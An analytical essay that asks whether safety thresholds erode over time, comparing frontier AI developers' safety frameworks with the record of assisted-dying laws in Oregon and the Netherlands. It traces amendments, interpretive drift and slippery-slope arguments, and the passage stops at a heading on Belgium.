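# Do safety thresholds in frontier AI policies erode over time? The record of assisted-dying laws and AI safety frameworks

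## What a safety threshold is and what would count as erosion

A safety threshold is a rule that requires someone to take a stated precaution, or to stop, once a certain condition holds. Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI models have written rules like this for themselves, and legislators have followed. A typical one forbids a developer to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until protections against that use are in place. Such a rule is easy to keep while no model is close to having that capability. Once a model has it, keeping the rule means delaying products and losing ground to rivals, and the question is whether the rules then stay in force or are weakened.

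Some safety thresholds erode over time, but erosion is not inevitable. Assisted-dying laws provide a long public record of comparable rules. The wording of some safeguards has stayed the same for decades. Legislatures have openly loosened others, and doctors and officials now interpret still others more permissively even though the text has not changed. AI safety frameworks are newer and have changed faster. The company that must follow a framework can usually also rewrite it, which is a better reason for concern than any supposed tendency of rules to weaken.

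### The parts of a threshold rule

A threshold rule has a trigger, a test for whether the trigger has occurred, a required safeguard, a decision-maker who applies the test, and an amendment power, which is the authority to change the rule, along with any conditions on using that authority. The table below compares Oregon's Death with Dignity Act of 1997, which lets doctors prescribe lethal drugs to dying patients, with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *Assisted Suicide and Slippery Slopes* (Finegan, 2024) examines the Oregon law's definition of terminal disease. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) excerpts OpenAI's framework and the policies of eleven other companies. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and it proposed policies of this kind in 2023.

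| Part | Oregon's Death with Dignity Act | OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incurable, irreversible disease that will cause death within six months | A model that gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat |
| Test | Two doctors' medical judgment | Evaluations of the model's abilities |
| Required safeguard | No prescription without that finding; repeated requests even with it | Protections that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release; security controls during development |
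| Decision-maker | The patient's doctors | OpenAI, with an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Amendment power | The legislature or the voters | OpenAI |

Meeting the trigger has opposite effects under the two rules. In Oregon, a patient who meets it gains access to something the law otherwise forbids. At OpenAI, a model that meets it cannot be deployed until its safeguards are in place, and at a higher level, "Critical", safeguards are required even during development. Oregon would therefore loosen its rule by extending the prognosis limit from six months to twelve, so that more patients would qualify. OpenAI would loosen its rule by raising the capability level that counts as High, so that fewer models would reach it.

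A rule can also weaken in one part while the rest stays the same. A developer might keep the trigger and the safeguard but switch to an evaluation that misses more of what the model can do. Nobody who compared only the headline rules would notice. Rules also differ in what determines their strictness. "Sufficiently minimize" sets no number, so its strictness depends largely on who decides what is sufficient. Oregon's rule does set a number, six months, but a doctor's forecast of death that far ahead is itself fairly uncertain.

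### Frontier safety frameworks and assisted-dying laws

A frontier safety framework is a policy published by a developer of frontier AI models, the most capable models of the day. It links capability thresholds, which are stated levels of AI ability, to the safeguards required at each level. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes an "if-then" structure with two decisions. The developer first asks whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if released without extra protection. If so, the developer asks whether the safeguards make the model safe enough to release or train further. The first such policy appeared in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies. Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds,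 and eight state conditions under which the company would halt development.

Assisted dying covers assisted suicide, where the patient takes a lethal drug that a doctor has prescribed, and euthanasia, where the doctor administers it. It makes a useful comparison because the laws spell out their safeguards, every amendment has a date, and public bodies count the deaths. Opponents also predicted erosion in advance, so their forecast can be checked. In 1993 the Supreme Court of Canada relied partly on that concern when it upheld a ban on assisted suicide, citing a "worrisome trend" in the Netherlands. Lewis (2007) points out in *The Empirical Slippery Slope from Voluntary to Non-Voluntary Euthanasia* that the majority gave no sources for this trend.

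### Four kinds of change

When people say a rule is "slipping", they may mean that its text has changed, that its interpretation has changed, that people are not complying with it, or that people are using it more while it stays the same.

Changes to a policy's wording can be traced in published documents. In March 2025 METR quoted OpenAI's original rule, under which the company could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after mitigation. By December it was quoting the replacement, under which OpenAI holds back a model at the High level until the company has sufficiently minimized the risk. The wording clearly changed, but it is harder to establish whether the protection is weaker, because safeguards count in the developer's favor under both versions.

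Interpretive drift is a change in how a rule is read while its text stays the same. Oregon's six-month definition of terminal illness has not changed, but state officials have confirmed that a patient with a chronic illness such as diabetes can qualify by refusing treatment and so becoming terminal. Finegan, a critic of such laws who chairs the board of the Anscombe Bioethics Centre, suspects that this reading developed over time but concedes that the statute's wording permits it. Drift is hard to catch because the existing wording can permit the new reading and because nobody votes on the change.

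Non-compliance can leave a rule's text and meaning unchanged. Dutch research from 1995, which Lewis cites, found that doctors who failed to report a case of euthanasia had generally missed a procedural safeguard, such as consulting a colleague or obtaining a written request. Their patients differed little from those in reported cases. Breaches are hard to count because a doctor who expects trouble has a reason not to report the case.

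Rising use is probably the most misleading sign of erosion. Suppose a hypothetical region allows assisted death only for patients with six months or less to live. In the first year 100 people apply, and doctors approve the 80 who meet the criterion. Ten years later the population is older, more people know about the law, and 600 apply. Doctors use the same criterion with the same care and approve 480, so deaths have risen sixfold without any erosion. In a second region with the same law and the same first year, only 90 people apply ten years later and doctors approve 75, but 15 of those 75 have a prognosis of a year or more. The rule there has eroded even though deaths have fallen. Measuring erosion therefore requires counting the approvals that fall outside the criterion as people first understood it, which total deaths do not show.

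Annual deaths under Oregon's law rose more than tenfold between 1998 and 2022, and Finegan takes the rise as strong evidence that the practice has become socially normal. He grants that any legalisation brings some normalisation, because it gives people a new option. He adds that use can grow beyond the reasons that first justified a law, for instance if more patients ask to die because they feel they are a burden. That may be a good argument for a new safeguard, but it does not show that an existing one has weakened. Likewise, if ten AI models cross a capability threshold in a year and all ten ship with the required protections, the rule is working.

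### The slippery slope, logical and empirical

The usual argument for expecting erosion is the slippery slope, the claim that taking the first step will lead to a bad outcome. Two arguments share that name, and each needs a different kind of support.

In the logical version, accepting one practice commits you to accepting another. *The Logical Link Between Voluntary and Non-Voluntary Euthanasia* (2022) sets this out for assisted dying: if respect for autonomy and beneficence (the duty to do patients good) together justify ending the life of a patient who asks, then beneficence justifies ending the life of a patient who cannot ask. Several prominent scholars do not accept this. One natural reply is that the justification needs both principles, so it fails without a request.

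One variant of the slippery slope argument moves by small steps: if a patient with six months to live may have help to die, then so may one with six months and a day, and so on. Jefferson's review *Slippery Slope Arguments* reports wide agreement that this form is invalid. A speed limit of 28 or 32 miles an hour might save as many lives as one of 30, but that does not show that all speeds are equally safe. Similarly, the exact position of a capability threshold is partly arbitrary, but that alone is no reason to give it up.

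Logical arguments also predict nothing by themselves, since a legislature can live with an inconsistency for decades. The empirical slippery slope is the prediction: permitting one practice makes a further, unwanted practice more likely. Write A for permitting the first practice and B for the arrival of the further one. The argument then needs

P(B | A) > P(B | not A),

where both sides refer to the same society, with and without the first step. A high probability of B given A is not enough. If B was coming anyway, refusing A prevents nothing.

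Lewis shows that few people have made this comparison. Critics of Dutch law pointed to about a thousand deaths in 1990 in which doctors ended a life without an explicit request. Dutch surveys put such cases at 0.8% of all deaths in 1990 and 0.7% in both 1995 and 2001. But euthanasia had been effectively legal since 1984, and nobody had surveyed doctors before that. The legal scholar John Keown inferred that the rate must have risen, because a regulated practice is harder to police than a banned one. Jocelyn Downie, another legal scholar, concluded from the stable rate that there was no slippery slope. Lewis rejects both inferences because there is no baseline, which seems right. The figures are evidence against a steady rise after 1990, but they don't rule out a jump between 1984 and 1990.

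Comparing countries does not support either side, because medical cultures evidently differ a lot for reasons unrelated to whether euthanasia is legal. Where it was illegal, surveys put the rate of ending life without request at 3.5% of deaths in Australia (by a method that drew heavy criticism), 0.33% in the United Kingdom and 0.06% in Italy. The European study that produced the Italian figure put the Dutch rate at 0.60%.

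Even a before-and-after comparison, which looks stronger, can mislead, because rates can change without a change in the law. Surveys in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, found a rate of 3.2% in 1998 and 1.5% in 2001–2002, both before legalisation. Had Belgium passed its law in 1999, supporters could have credited it with halving the rate.

Van der Burg (1993), in *Slippery Slope Arguments by Douglas Walton*, objects that a first step may be a symptom of a wider social process rather than the cause of what follows. For example, growing respect for patients' choices could be the common cause of a first law and its later extension. He writes that many American observers of Dutch history saw criteria abandoned one after another, while many Dutch participants saw a society that settled the easier cases and then took up the harder ones, along a "winding road". The order of events is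 much the same in both accounts, so it cannot show which is correct.

Van der Burg also proposes a narrower definition that is useful for AI. He argues that a slippery slope is a series of similar actions by the same actor, whereas an insult that leads to a fight and then a vendetta is a spiral of action and reaction. By this definition, a developer that relaxes its own rule step by step is on a slope, while developers that relax their rules because their rivals did are in a spiral. Some frameworks provide for the second case with a competitor clause, which lets a developer lower its safeguards, or not pause, because of what others do. A firmer promise by one company might stop a slope but would do much less to stop a spiral.

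The empirical argument still has some force. Jefferson describes experiments by Corner, Hahn and Oaksford in which people judged whether an area had enough animal species to deserve protected status. When they learned that a similar area had received it, a significant number changed their minds about their own. So precedents can change where people draw a line, at least where similarity is easy to measure. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has described other ways this can happen without anyone changing their mind. Van der Burg (2012), in *Slippery Slope Arguments*, concludes that such arguments are seldom fully convincing but may shift the burden of proof in law. That seems about the right weight to give them, and it means that whoever wants to loosen a safeguard should provide the evidence.

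### Outcomes, and the test for erosion

A rule can hold, loosen, tighten, be replaced or be deferred. It holds if its text, interpretation and compliance protect about as well as they did at the start. It loosens if they protect less and tightens if they protect more. It is replaced if its makers substitute a different kind of rule that can't easily be called stricter or laxer. It is deferred if they postpone the date it becomes binding.

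Erosion is a change in how a rule is written, interpreted or followed that reduces the protection it gives, without evidence that the lost protection was unneeded. A justified revision is a change supported by better evidence, and it can loosen or tighten the rule. Suppose a law imposes a fifteen-day wait, and ten years of good records show that the wait neither changed a decision nor exposed a mistake. Dropping the wait on that evidence would be a justified revision. If legislators dropped it because clinics found it awkward, without examining whether it was needed, that would be erosion even if someone later showed that the wait had been useless.

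The test is harder to apply when values change. A court may strike down a rule on who may receive an assisted death because it finds the rule unfair, with no new evidence about safety. Under the definition above, this is erosion of a protection, whether or not the court was right. The philosopher Thomas Douglas, whose argument Jefferson discusses, holds that later generations' acceptance of a practice is some evidence that it is permissible. This argument has some force when the people who change their minds have nothing to gain, but much less when a company revises a rule that is delaying its own product.

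Another difficulty is that if a competitor has already released a dangerous model without safeguards, a developer can argue that its own safeguards no longer protect anyone. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes a fixed baseline, which stays at a chosen date whatever others do, from a marginal one, which counts only the risk a model adds to what is already available. The Forum acknowledges that a fixed baseline may put a careful developer at a disadvantage, while a marginal one permits "risk creep", in which each release adds too little risk to cross a line but the releases together add a lot. Checking only the latest change would miss this gradual erosion, which shows up when the current rule is compared with the one first adopted.

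A framework can change often without eroding. All twelve policies in METR's overview provide for updates, which makes sense because developers are writing rules for abilities that no model had when they began, with little historical data. The changes also go in both directions. Between METR's March and December 2025 editions, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks its framework covers, and OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list. METR's *Published company policies* lists Anthropic's policy at version 3.1, which shows that the company has used its power to amend the policy, but not whether the revisions strengthened or weakened it. Anthropic can make such changes by its own decision, whereas changing Oregon's six-month threshold would require an act of the legislature or a ballot measure.

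## Assisted dying in Oregon and other US states

Oregon has the oldest assisted-dying law still in force in the United States, so its safeguards have had the longest time to erode. Voters approved the Death with Dignity Act in 1994, and nearly 60% voted to keep it when the legislature asked them to repeal it in 1997, according to legislative analyst Nieubuurt's *HB 2279 Staff Measure Summary* (2023).

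### The original safeguards

Under the original Act, a patient had to be at least 18, live in Oregon and be "capable", or able to make and communicate health care decisions. The patient first made an oral request to the doctor in charge of treating the illness. That doctor had to find that the patient was acting voluntarily and had an incurable disease that would cause death within six months, and had to explain alternatives such as hospice care. A second doctor then examined the patient and confirmed the findings in writing. If either doctor suspected that depression or another mental disorder was impairing the patient's judgment, they had to refer the patient to a psychiatrist or psychologist, who could block the prescription.

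The patient also signed a written request before two witnesses, one of whom could not be a relative, an heir or an employee of the treating facility. The patient had to repeat the oral request at least 15 days after first making it. The doctor could prescribe only after those 15 days and at least 48 hours after the written request. Patients then took the drug themselves, since the Act does not authorize anyone to end a life by lethal injection.

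The first amendments, in the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Chapter 423 Oregon Laws 1999*, mostly tightened these steps. A specialist who saw a referred patient already had to rule out any disorder that impaired judgment, and now also had to find the patient capable. Doctors had to ask for proof of residency, and nobody could qualify solely because of age or disability. The Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon's Death with Dignity Act* includes the current text and the amendment history of each section. Legislators have never amended the sections on the second doctor, the witnesses or lethal injection, but they have loosened two others, on the waiting period and residency.

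### The waiting period

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 579* (2019) created an exemption, in force since 2020, for patients who both doctors agree are likely to die before the waiting period ends. These patients can repeat the oral request at any time, and the doctor can prescribe as soon as they have made the second oral request and the written one, so the whole process could take a day.

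Senator Floyd Prozanski, a chief sponsor, told a House committee that many patients with less than 15 days to live were in great pain and wanted to move faster, according to The Lund Report, an Oregon health news site. Doctors who opposed the bill replied that people so close to death may lack the cognitive ability to consent, and that a wait gives a doctor or a relative time to step in. Prozanski's evidence covered the harm of the wait to patients, but not how many people changed their minds during the 15 days or how many errors came to light. A better argument for the exemption is that a patient with ten days to live would die before a 15-day wait ended, so requiring the wait amounts to refusing the request.

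The exemption covered 193 of the 637 people who received prescriptions in 2025, or 30%, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026). In 2022 it covered 109 people, or 25%, according to PCCEF, a doctors' group that opposes the law. These figures are a rough measure of how many applicants a strict 15-day wait would exclude, if the doctors' forecasts are about right.

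Other states have shortened the wait for everyone. The current waiting periods below come from *A Comprehensive Descriptive Matrix for the Restrictiveness of International Assisted Dying Programs* (2026), an appendix to a *Harvard Law Review* article.

| State | Original wait | Current wait | Exemption when death is near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 15 days | 15 days | Yes, since 2020 |
| California | 15 days | 48 hours, since 2022 | No |
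| Washington | 15 days | 7 days, since 2023 | No |
| Colorado | 15 days | 7 days, since 2024 | Yes, if death is likely within 48 hours |
| Hawaii | 20 days | 5 days, since 2023 | Yes |
| New Mexico | 48 hours | 48 hours | Yes |

Oregon's default wait is now among the longest in the country, level with those of Vermont, Maine, New Jersey and the District of Columbia.

California made the largest cut, reducing its waiting period by 87%, from 15 days to 48 hours. If half of all applicants died within 30 days of their first request and the daily risk of death were constant, 29% would die during a 15-day wait and 4.5% during a 48-hour wait. About a quarter of applicants would therefore live long enough to choose assisted death under the shorter wait but not under the longer one.

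Oregon's exemption and California's cut from fifteen days to two help much the same patients, those likely to die while waiting. Oregon keeps the full wait for everyone else, while California's cut also applies to people with months to live, who were unlikely to die during the wait. Legislators would need separate evidence that two days of reflection protect those patients about as well as fifteen.

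### The residency rule

The residency rule ended because of a lawsuit. Nicholas Gideonse, a Portland doctor, sued state officials on 28 October 2021 with the backing of Compassion & Choices, an assisted-dying advocacy group. Compassion & Choices' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2021) argued that the rule was unconstitutional because the Privileges and Immunities Clause bars a state from denying visitors medical care that it allows its residents unless it has a substantial reason, and because the rule discriminated against commerce between states. Gideonse's clinic was about eleven miles from the Washington border, and he had treated at least 16 Washington residents in the previous year.

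No court ruled on either claim. Oregon settled in March 2022 without taking a position on the constitutional question (Templeton, *What Oregon's Death with Dignity settlement means for terminally ill patients*, 2022). The state agreed to stop enforcing its residency rule and to propose repealing it (Oregon Health Authority, *Repealing Residency Requirement in the Oregon Death with Dignity Act*, 2022). The House passed the repeal in March 2023 and the Senate in June, and it took effect on 13 July (Oregon Legislative Assembly, *House Bill 2279*, 2023). The rule therefore stayed in the statute for more than fifteen months after the state agreed to stop enforcing it. Vermont repealed its residency rule in May 2023, while the other states with assisted-dying statutes have kept theirs.

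Oregon Right to Life, which opposed the change, told Templeton that at least half of recipients had known the prescribing doctor for less than five weeks, and argued that doctors would be more likely to miss depression in patients from elsewhere. The settlement resolved a legal dispute without answering that argument. But the residency requirement may have added little protection, since visitors must still meet every other requirement.

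Few prescriptions have gone to people living outside Oregon so far. They received 24 in 2024 and 37 in 2025, about 4% and 6% of each year's total. The Oregon Health Authority's *Death with Dignity Act prescriptions continued rise in 2025* (2026) attributes the 29% jump in prescriptions in 2023 largely to the repeal, but that is hard to reconcile with these counts. A 29% rise to 561, the total recorded at the time, means roughly 126 extra prescriptions. Even if nonresidents had received as many prescriptions in 2023 as in 2025, they would account for less than a third of the increase.

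### Bills that failed

Legislators have tried to loosen the Act more often than they have succeeded. *House Bill 3337* (2015) would have changed the definition of terminal disease, but the limit is still six months. In 2019, House Bill 2232 would have widened the definition (Miles 2019, *Open Government Impact Statement*), but it died in committee. Jefferson Public Radio reported on two bills that would have dropped the time limit and required only that a patient's disease would eventually be fatal. Compassion & Choices did not back them, and a spokesman said the group supported the Act "as it is".

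The self-administration requirement came closer to changing. House Bill 2217 would have let patients take the drug by means other than swallowing. Its supporters wanted to help the few patients who cannot swallow, but the bill reopened the argument about where assisted suicide ends and euthanasia begins, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Bill reopens debate over assisted suicide in Oregon* (2019). The House passed the bill 37 to 21, but it then died in committee (LegiScan, *OR HB2217*, 2019).

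The most persistent effort has been to cut the wait for everyone. As introduced, Senate Bill 1003 would have cut it to 48 hours and let nurse practitioners and physician assistants take on the doctors' role (The Lund Report, 2025). The Oregon Medical Association criticized the bill, and some people in the movement that had campaigned for the Act objected that it would remove safeguards (The Lund Report, 2025). By June the proposed wait was seven days (Portland Tribune, *Oregon bill would reduce administrative burden for patients seeking physician assisted suicide*, 2025). A Senate committee approved the bill by three votes to two (Pascone, *SB 1003 B Staff Measure Summary*, 2025), but the legislature adjourned later that month without passing it. A 2023 bill that also proposed a 48-hour wait had cleared a committee by the same vote and gone no further.

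### Have doctors widened the meaning of "terminal"?

The six-month limit has survived every attempt to amend it, so any loosening must be in how doctors apply it. Finegan reports in *Assisted Suicide and Slippery Slopes* that the officials who accepted untreated diabetes as terminal also said, when asked, that a patient could still qualify after refusing a treatment that might cure the disease. The law requires an "incurable and irreversible" disease, and diabetes is at least incurable, so the answer about curable diseases is harder to reconcile with the text.

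Finegan also points to a change in the recorded illnesses. Cancer accounted for an average of 81% of deaths under the Act from 1998 to 2007 and 66% from 2018 to 2022. The share was 61% in 2025. The first three annual reports listed diseases such as AIDS, heart failure and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease. Reports for 2020 and 2021 added arthritis, hernia, complications from a fall and anorexia, among others. These less obviously terminal conditions together accounted for about eight deaths a year. The falling share of cancer is weak evidence by itself, because people dying of heart or nerve disease always qualified and may have learned about the law later.

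The anorexia entries are the most disputed. The word can mean anorexia nervosa, an eating disorder from which many people recover, or the loss of appetite common in advanced illness. The listing doesn't show which was meant. Only if the patients had the eating disorder would doctors have treated a psychiatric illness as terminal, which would seriously widen the criterion. This is plausible, because in 2022 Jennifer Gaudiani, a Colorado doctor, and her co-authors described three patients with severe anorexia nervosa as terminal, and at least one received a prescription for lethal drugs.

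Patients who live longer than doctors predicted might be another sign of drift. Of those who died under the Act in 2025, 6% had lived more than six months after receiving the prescription, compared with 4.3% in 1998–2023. Finegan rightly treats such figures as a minimum, because they leave out patients who took the drug within six months but would otherwise have lived longer. He also notes that the longest gap each year between a first request and death averaged 536 days up to 2018 and 1,384 days in 2019–2022. This increase is limited evidence of drift, because each year's longest gap comes from a single patient and is likely to be longer when there are more patients.

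The public data don't show how many approvals fall outside the original criterion. Tom Jeanne of the Oregon Health Authority told an Irish parliamentary committee that the agency does not investigate whether patients met the criteria or how doctors reached a prognosis. The agency reports breaches it notices to the licensing board, but it made no referrals in 2025 for failing to comply with the reporting rules.

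### Depression and vulnerable patients

In 1998 doctors wrote 24 prescriptions under the Act, and 16 people died from taking the drugs. In 2025 there were 637 prescriptions and 400 deaths, about 1% of all deaths in the state. The 2025 death count is a first count and will probably rise, so it does not yet show that deaths fell from 2024. The Oregon Health Authority's *Aid-in-dying deaths drop while prescriptions increase, OHA report shows* (2025) put deaths in 2024 at 376, and the agency has since revised that to 421.

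Doctors now refer a smaller share of patients for psychiatric evaluation. In the Act's first three years, they referred roughly a quarter of the patients who went on to die under it. The share was 2.7% across 1998–2023 and 0.5%, or two people, in 2025. Doctors also know their patients for less time. The median relationship was nine weeks for deaths in 1998–2023 and four weeks in 2025. One doctor wrote 101 of the 637 prescriptions in 2025.

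A low referral rate is a concern because the best direct evidence suggests that depression is not rare among applicants. *Prevalence of Depression and Anxiety in Patients Requesting Physicians' Aid in Dying* (Ganzini, Goy and Dobscha, 2008) reports interviews with 58 Oregonians who had sought help to die, 15 of whom met the criteria for depression. Eighteen of the 58 obtained a prescription. Three of those 18 were depressed, and all three died by taking the drug. The sample is small, and these deaths may have been lawful, since the Act excludes only patients whose depression impairs their judgment. But they show that depressed patients can complete the process.

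*Legal Physician-Assisted Dying in Oregon and the Netherlands* (Battin, van der Heide and colleagues, 2007) examined whether people in vulnerable groups are more likely to have an assisted death. It compared the rate in each group with the rate in the wider population, using Oregon's annual reports for 1998–2006, some smaller Oregon studies, and Dutch national surveys of deaths from 1990 to 2005. It found no heightened risk for women, elderly people, the poor, people with little education, ethnic minorities, or people with disabilities or psychiatric illness. It did find a heightened risk for people with AIDS, but in Oregon that finding was based on a handful of deaths.

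Finlay and George (2011) criticised the study in a reply in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. They argued that people in any social group may be vulnerable to choosing death because of grief, personality or emotional state, which categories such as race, sex and income miss. They also said that older people do use Oregon's law most, and cited later evidence that depressed patients had received prescriptions. These are fair objections to any broad claim that the law is safe for vulnerable people, but they are weaker against the narrower finding that poor and uneducated patients were not over-represented.

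More recent work supports that narrower finding. *Barriers and Safeguards* (2026), the *Harvard Law Review* article, reviewed studies from several countries and found no conclusive evidence that socioeconomically vulnerable people are more likely to have an assisted death. If anything, they seem less likely to have one, perhaps because they have less access to health care generally. No jurisdiction records the incomes of those who die, so researchers have had to estimate incomes from home addresses.

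The share of patients who cited being a burden on others rose, which worried critics, but the rise has partly reversed. Finegan reports that the share averaged 34% in 1998–2002 and 53% in 2018–2022. It was 41% in 2024 and 40% in 2025.

### Stability or slow loosening

Those who see Oregon's law as stable can point to a failed prediction. In 2005 the legal philosopher John Finnis told a British parliamentary committee that if the United States widely adopted laws like Oregon's, the line between assisted suicide and euthanasia would be "rapidly gone through". About a dozen American jurisdictions now allow assisted dying, and none lets a doctor administer the drug. All those with a statute still require a prognosis of six months or less to live. Canada dropped its end-of-life requirement in 2021, and Australian states that built on the Oregon model let a clinician administer the drug in some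 cases. In 2023 the bioethicist Richard Huxtable told Irish legislators that Oregon had not produced a slippery slope, although he thought the Netherlands and Canada had.

Apart from the 1999 amendments, nearly every substantive change has made an assisted death easier to obtain, which supports the case for slow loosening. Nearly a third of recipients now use an exemption from the waiting period, the residency rule is gone, and psychiatric referral has almost disappeared without a vote. Finegan calls the result a slope with a "relatively low gradient".

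Both accounts are largely right, because they describe different rules. The core limits on who may die and how have held, probably because changing them takes a majority in both chambers and groups that support the law have not united to expand it. Safeguards have been weaker where they delay eligible patients or depend on one doctor's suspicion.

Two of the codes below are judgment calls. The prognosis rule is coded as held because its wording mostly permits officials' interpretation and there is little evidence of wider use. Psychiatric referral is coded as loosened, despite its stricter wording, because doctors now refer so few patients. Outside Oregon, California, Washington, Colorado and Hawaii loosened their waiting periods, and New Mexico's held.

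| Oregon safeguard | In 1997 | In 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 18 or older | Same | Held |
| Resident | Oregon residents only | No residency rule | Loosened |
| Capable | Both doctors must agree | Same | Held |
| Psychiatric referral | If either doctor suspects impaired judgment | Stricter wording, very little use | Loosened |
| Prognosis | Death within six months | Same wording, possibly a wider reading | Held |
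| Two doctors | One treats, one confirms | Same | Held |
| Requests | Two oral, one written | Same | Held |
| Waiting period | 15 days for everyone | 15 days, with an exemption when death is near | Loosened |
| Self-administration | Patient takes the drug | Same | Held |

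## Assisted dying in the Netherlands and Belgium

Oregon's law requires that a patient be expected to die within six months, and legislators have not changed that limit. The Dutch and Belgian euthanasia laws, both in force since 2002, set no such limit. Their main criterion is suffering, which nobody can measure, so how they are applied depends heavily on who interprets them.

### The Dutch criteria and who applies them

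Dutch doctors practised euthanasia fairly openly for years before the Act. In 1984 the Supreme Court accepted that a doctor torn between preserving life and relieving suffering could plead necessity. The Act largely put into law the criteria that judges and doctors had worked out since then. Ending a life on request remains a crime, but a doctor who meets the criteria and reports the death commits no offence.

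The official review of the Dutch law, van der Heide, Legemaate and colleagues' *Vierde evaluatie Wet toetsing levensbeëindiging op verzoek en hulp bij zelfdoding* (2023), lists six criteria. The doctor must be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered, and that the suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement. The doctor must have explained the patient's situation and outlook to them, and both must have concluded that there is no reasonable alternative. At least one independent doctor must see the patient and give a written opinion. The doctor must carry out the procedure with due medical care.

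The criteria do not require a terminal illness, and "unbearable" has no fixed meaning. The evaluators call the criteria open norms and say the legislature deliberately left room for changing views in society. In practice, the patient describes the suffering and the treating doctor decides whether the description is convincing. After the death, a review committee judges whether the doctor could reasonably have been convinced, which is an easier test to pass than whether the suffering was unbearable.

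Each regional committee includes a lawyer, a doctor and an ethicist. The doctor who assisted the death reports it to the municipal coroner, who sends the file to the committee. If the committee approves, the case normally ends there. If it doesn't, the file goes to the public prosecutors and the health inspectorate. The committees also publish a Euthanasia Code, updated regularly, that explains how they read the criteria, so a doctor checking what the law requires will consult the Code before the statute.

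From 2017 to 2022 the committees found fault with 44 of 42,396 reported cases, or 0.1%, most often over the consultation with the independent doctor. Prosecutors took none of the 44 to court, and the inspectorate filed one disciplinary complaint, which ended in a warning. In 2024 the committees referred six of 9,958 cases, all for procedural errors, according to Dutch News' *Euthanasia cases rise 10%, more psychiatric-related deaths* (2025). Such low figures could mean that doctors are careful or that reviewers are lenient. Committee members now handle over 95% of reports online without meeting to discuss them. One doctor told the evaluators that the review was a paper exercise, because the committee sees what the doctor chose to write down. This seems to be the most serious limit of review after death, since the committee can assess the doctor's reasoning but not the patient's suffering.

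### How the Dutch rule widened

The largest legal step came before the Act. In 1991 the psychiatrist Boudewijn Chabot helped a physically healthy woman of 50 to kill herself. Both her sons had died, and she had refused further treatment. The Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that suffering need not have a physical cause and that the patient need not be dying. It still convicted Chabot because none of the experts he consulted had examined her, but it imposed no punishment. The ruling therefore widened an eligibility criterion and tightened a procedural safeguard by requiring an independent doctor to see the patient in psychiatric cases. The Act later required this in every case.

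Den Exter (2025), in *Euthanasia Review Report*, writes that the Act was initially aimed at physical suffering and that its scope gradually extended. This is doubtful as a statement about the law, because the Chabot ruling was almost eight years old when the Act took effect, but it is fairer as a description of practice. Doctors reported 115 psychiatric cases in 2022 (about 1.3% of the total), 138 in 2023, 219 in 2024 and 174 in 2025. In March 2025, committee experts urged doctors to be more cautious in psychiatric cases, especially with younger patients, as Eunews reported. The warning may have contributed to that year's fall, although one year's figures can't establish that.

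The courts have also refused to widen the rule. In 1998 a family doctor helped Edward Brongersma to die. Brongersma was an 86-year-old former senator who had no serious illness but was tired of life. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that suffering must come mainly from a recognised medical condition, physical or mental. Campaigners have since tried to open a route for older people who consider their lives complete. A member's bill of 2020 would have allowed assisted suicide from the age of 75 without any medical ground, but it had not become law when the evaluators reported in May 2023. Some of the people the bill was meant to help may already be eligible, because a patient with failing sight, hearing loss and arthritis can qualify if the combination causes unbearable suffering. Doctors reported 379 cases of this general kind in 2022.

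Interpretation has drifted most clearly on the suffering criterion. The evaluators compared successive annual reports and editions of the Euthanasia Code and found that the patient's own experience was given increasing weight, both in judging suffering and in deciding whether an alternative treatment is reasonable. The previous evaluation, in 2017, had reported no new developments in how the criteria were interpreted. Jeroen Recourt, who chairs the Regional Euthanasia Review Committees, wrote after their first 25 years that views on patient autonomy had changed and that the Act "provides scope for this development".

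He is right about the Act. Legislators authorised this sort of change in advance, which makes it legitimate. But the change still counts as erosion, because nobody produced evidence that the stricter reading had failed to protect anyone. It is hard to say how much protection patients have lost, because most have advanced physical illnesses and would probably satisfy either reading.

The 2020 ruling on advanced dementia went further. In 2016, Marinou Arends, a nursing-home doctor, ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease. The woman had asked for euthanasia in writing while still competent, but part of the document suggested she expected to choose the moment herself. By then she could no longer do so. Arends put a sedative in her coffee beforehand without telling her. The review committee found against Arends, and prosecutors brought the first criminal case under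 the Act.

The Act already let doctors follow the written request of a patient who could no longer express a wish, with the due-care criteria applying "by analogy", a phrase it did not define. On 21 April 2020 the Supreme Court let Arends's acquittal stand and clarified how the criteria applied. A doctor may act on a clear enough written request even though the patient can no longer confirm it, and may use other evidence, such as what relatives report, to interpret unclear wording. The patient must still be suffering unbearably. The committees then revised their code to match the ruling.

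Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, asked the health minister about the prosecution service's complaints that the committees had misread the judgment, and whether parliament could tighten the Act in response. The minister answered that the legislature was free to narrow, widen or otherwise change the Act. By 2023 it had not changed the Act, and the evaluators recommended that it consider spelling out the clause. Euthanasia in advanced dementia has remained rare. In 2022, seven of the 288 dementia cases involved patients with advanced disease, and in 2025 the patient was no longer competent in 11 of the 499 cases.

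The newest change is a Dutch government regulation, in force since February 2024, under which doctors may end the life of an incurably ill child aged 1 to 12 who is suffering unbearably, if the parents agree. The government expected five to ten cases a year. A similar scheme for newborns dates from the 2000s. The Act covers patients from the age of 12, with parental consent required up to 16. Dutch law does not treat younger children as able to make a valid request, so even a generous interpretation of the Act could not cover them.

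These schemes fit the slippery-slope prediction better than anything else in the Dutch record. Opponents said that accepting euthanasia on request would lead to accepting it without a request, and the state has openly done so for two small groups of patients. It is less certain that accepting the first led to accepting the second, because paediatricians already faced these cases and the beneficence argument for acting does not depend on adults' requests.

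### Belgium's votes and its review commission

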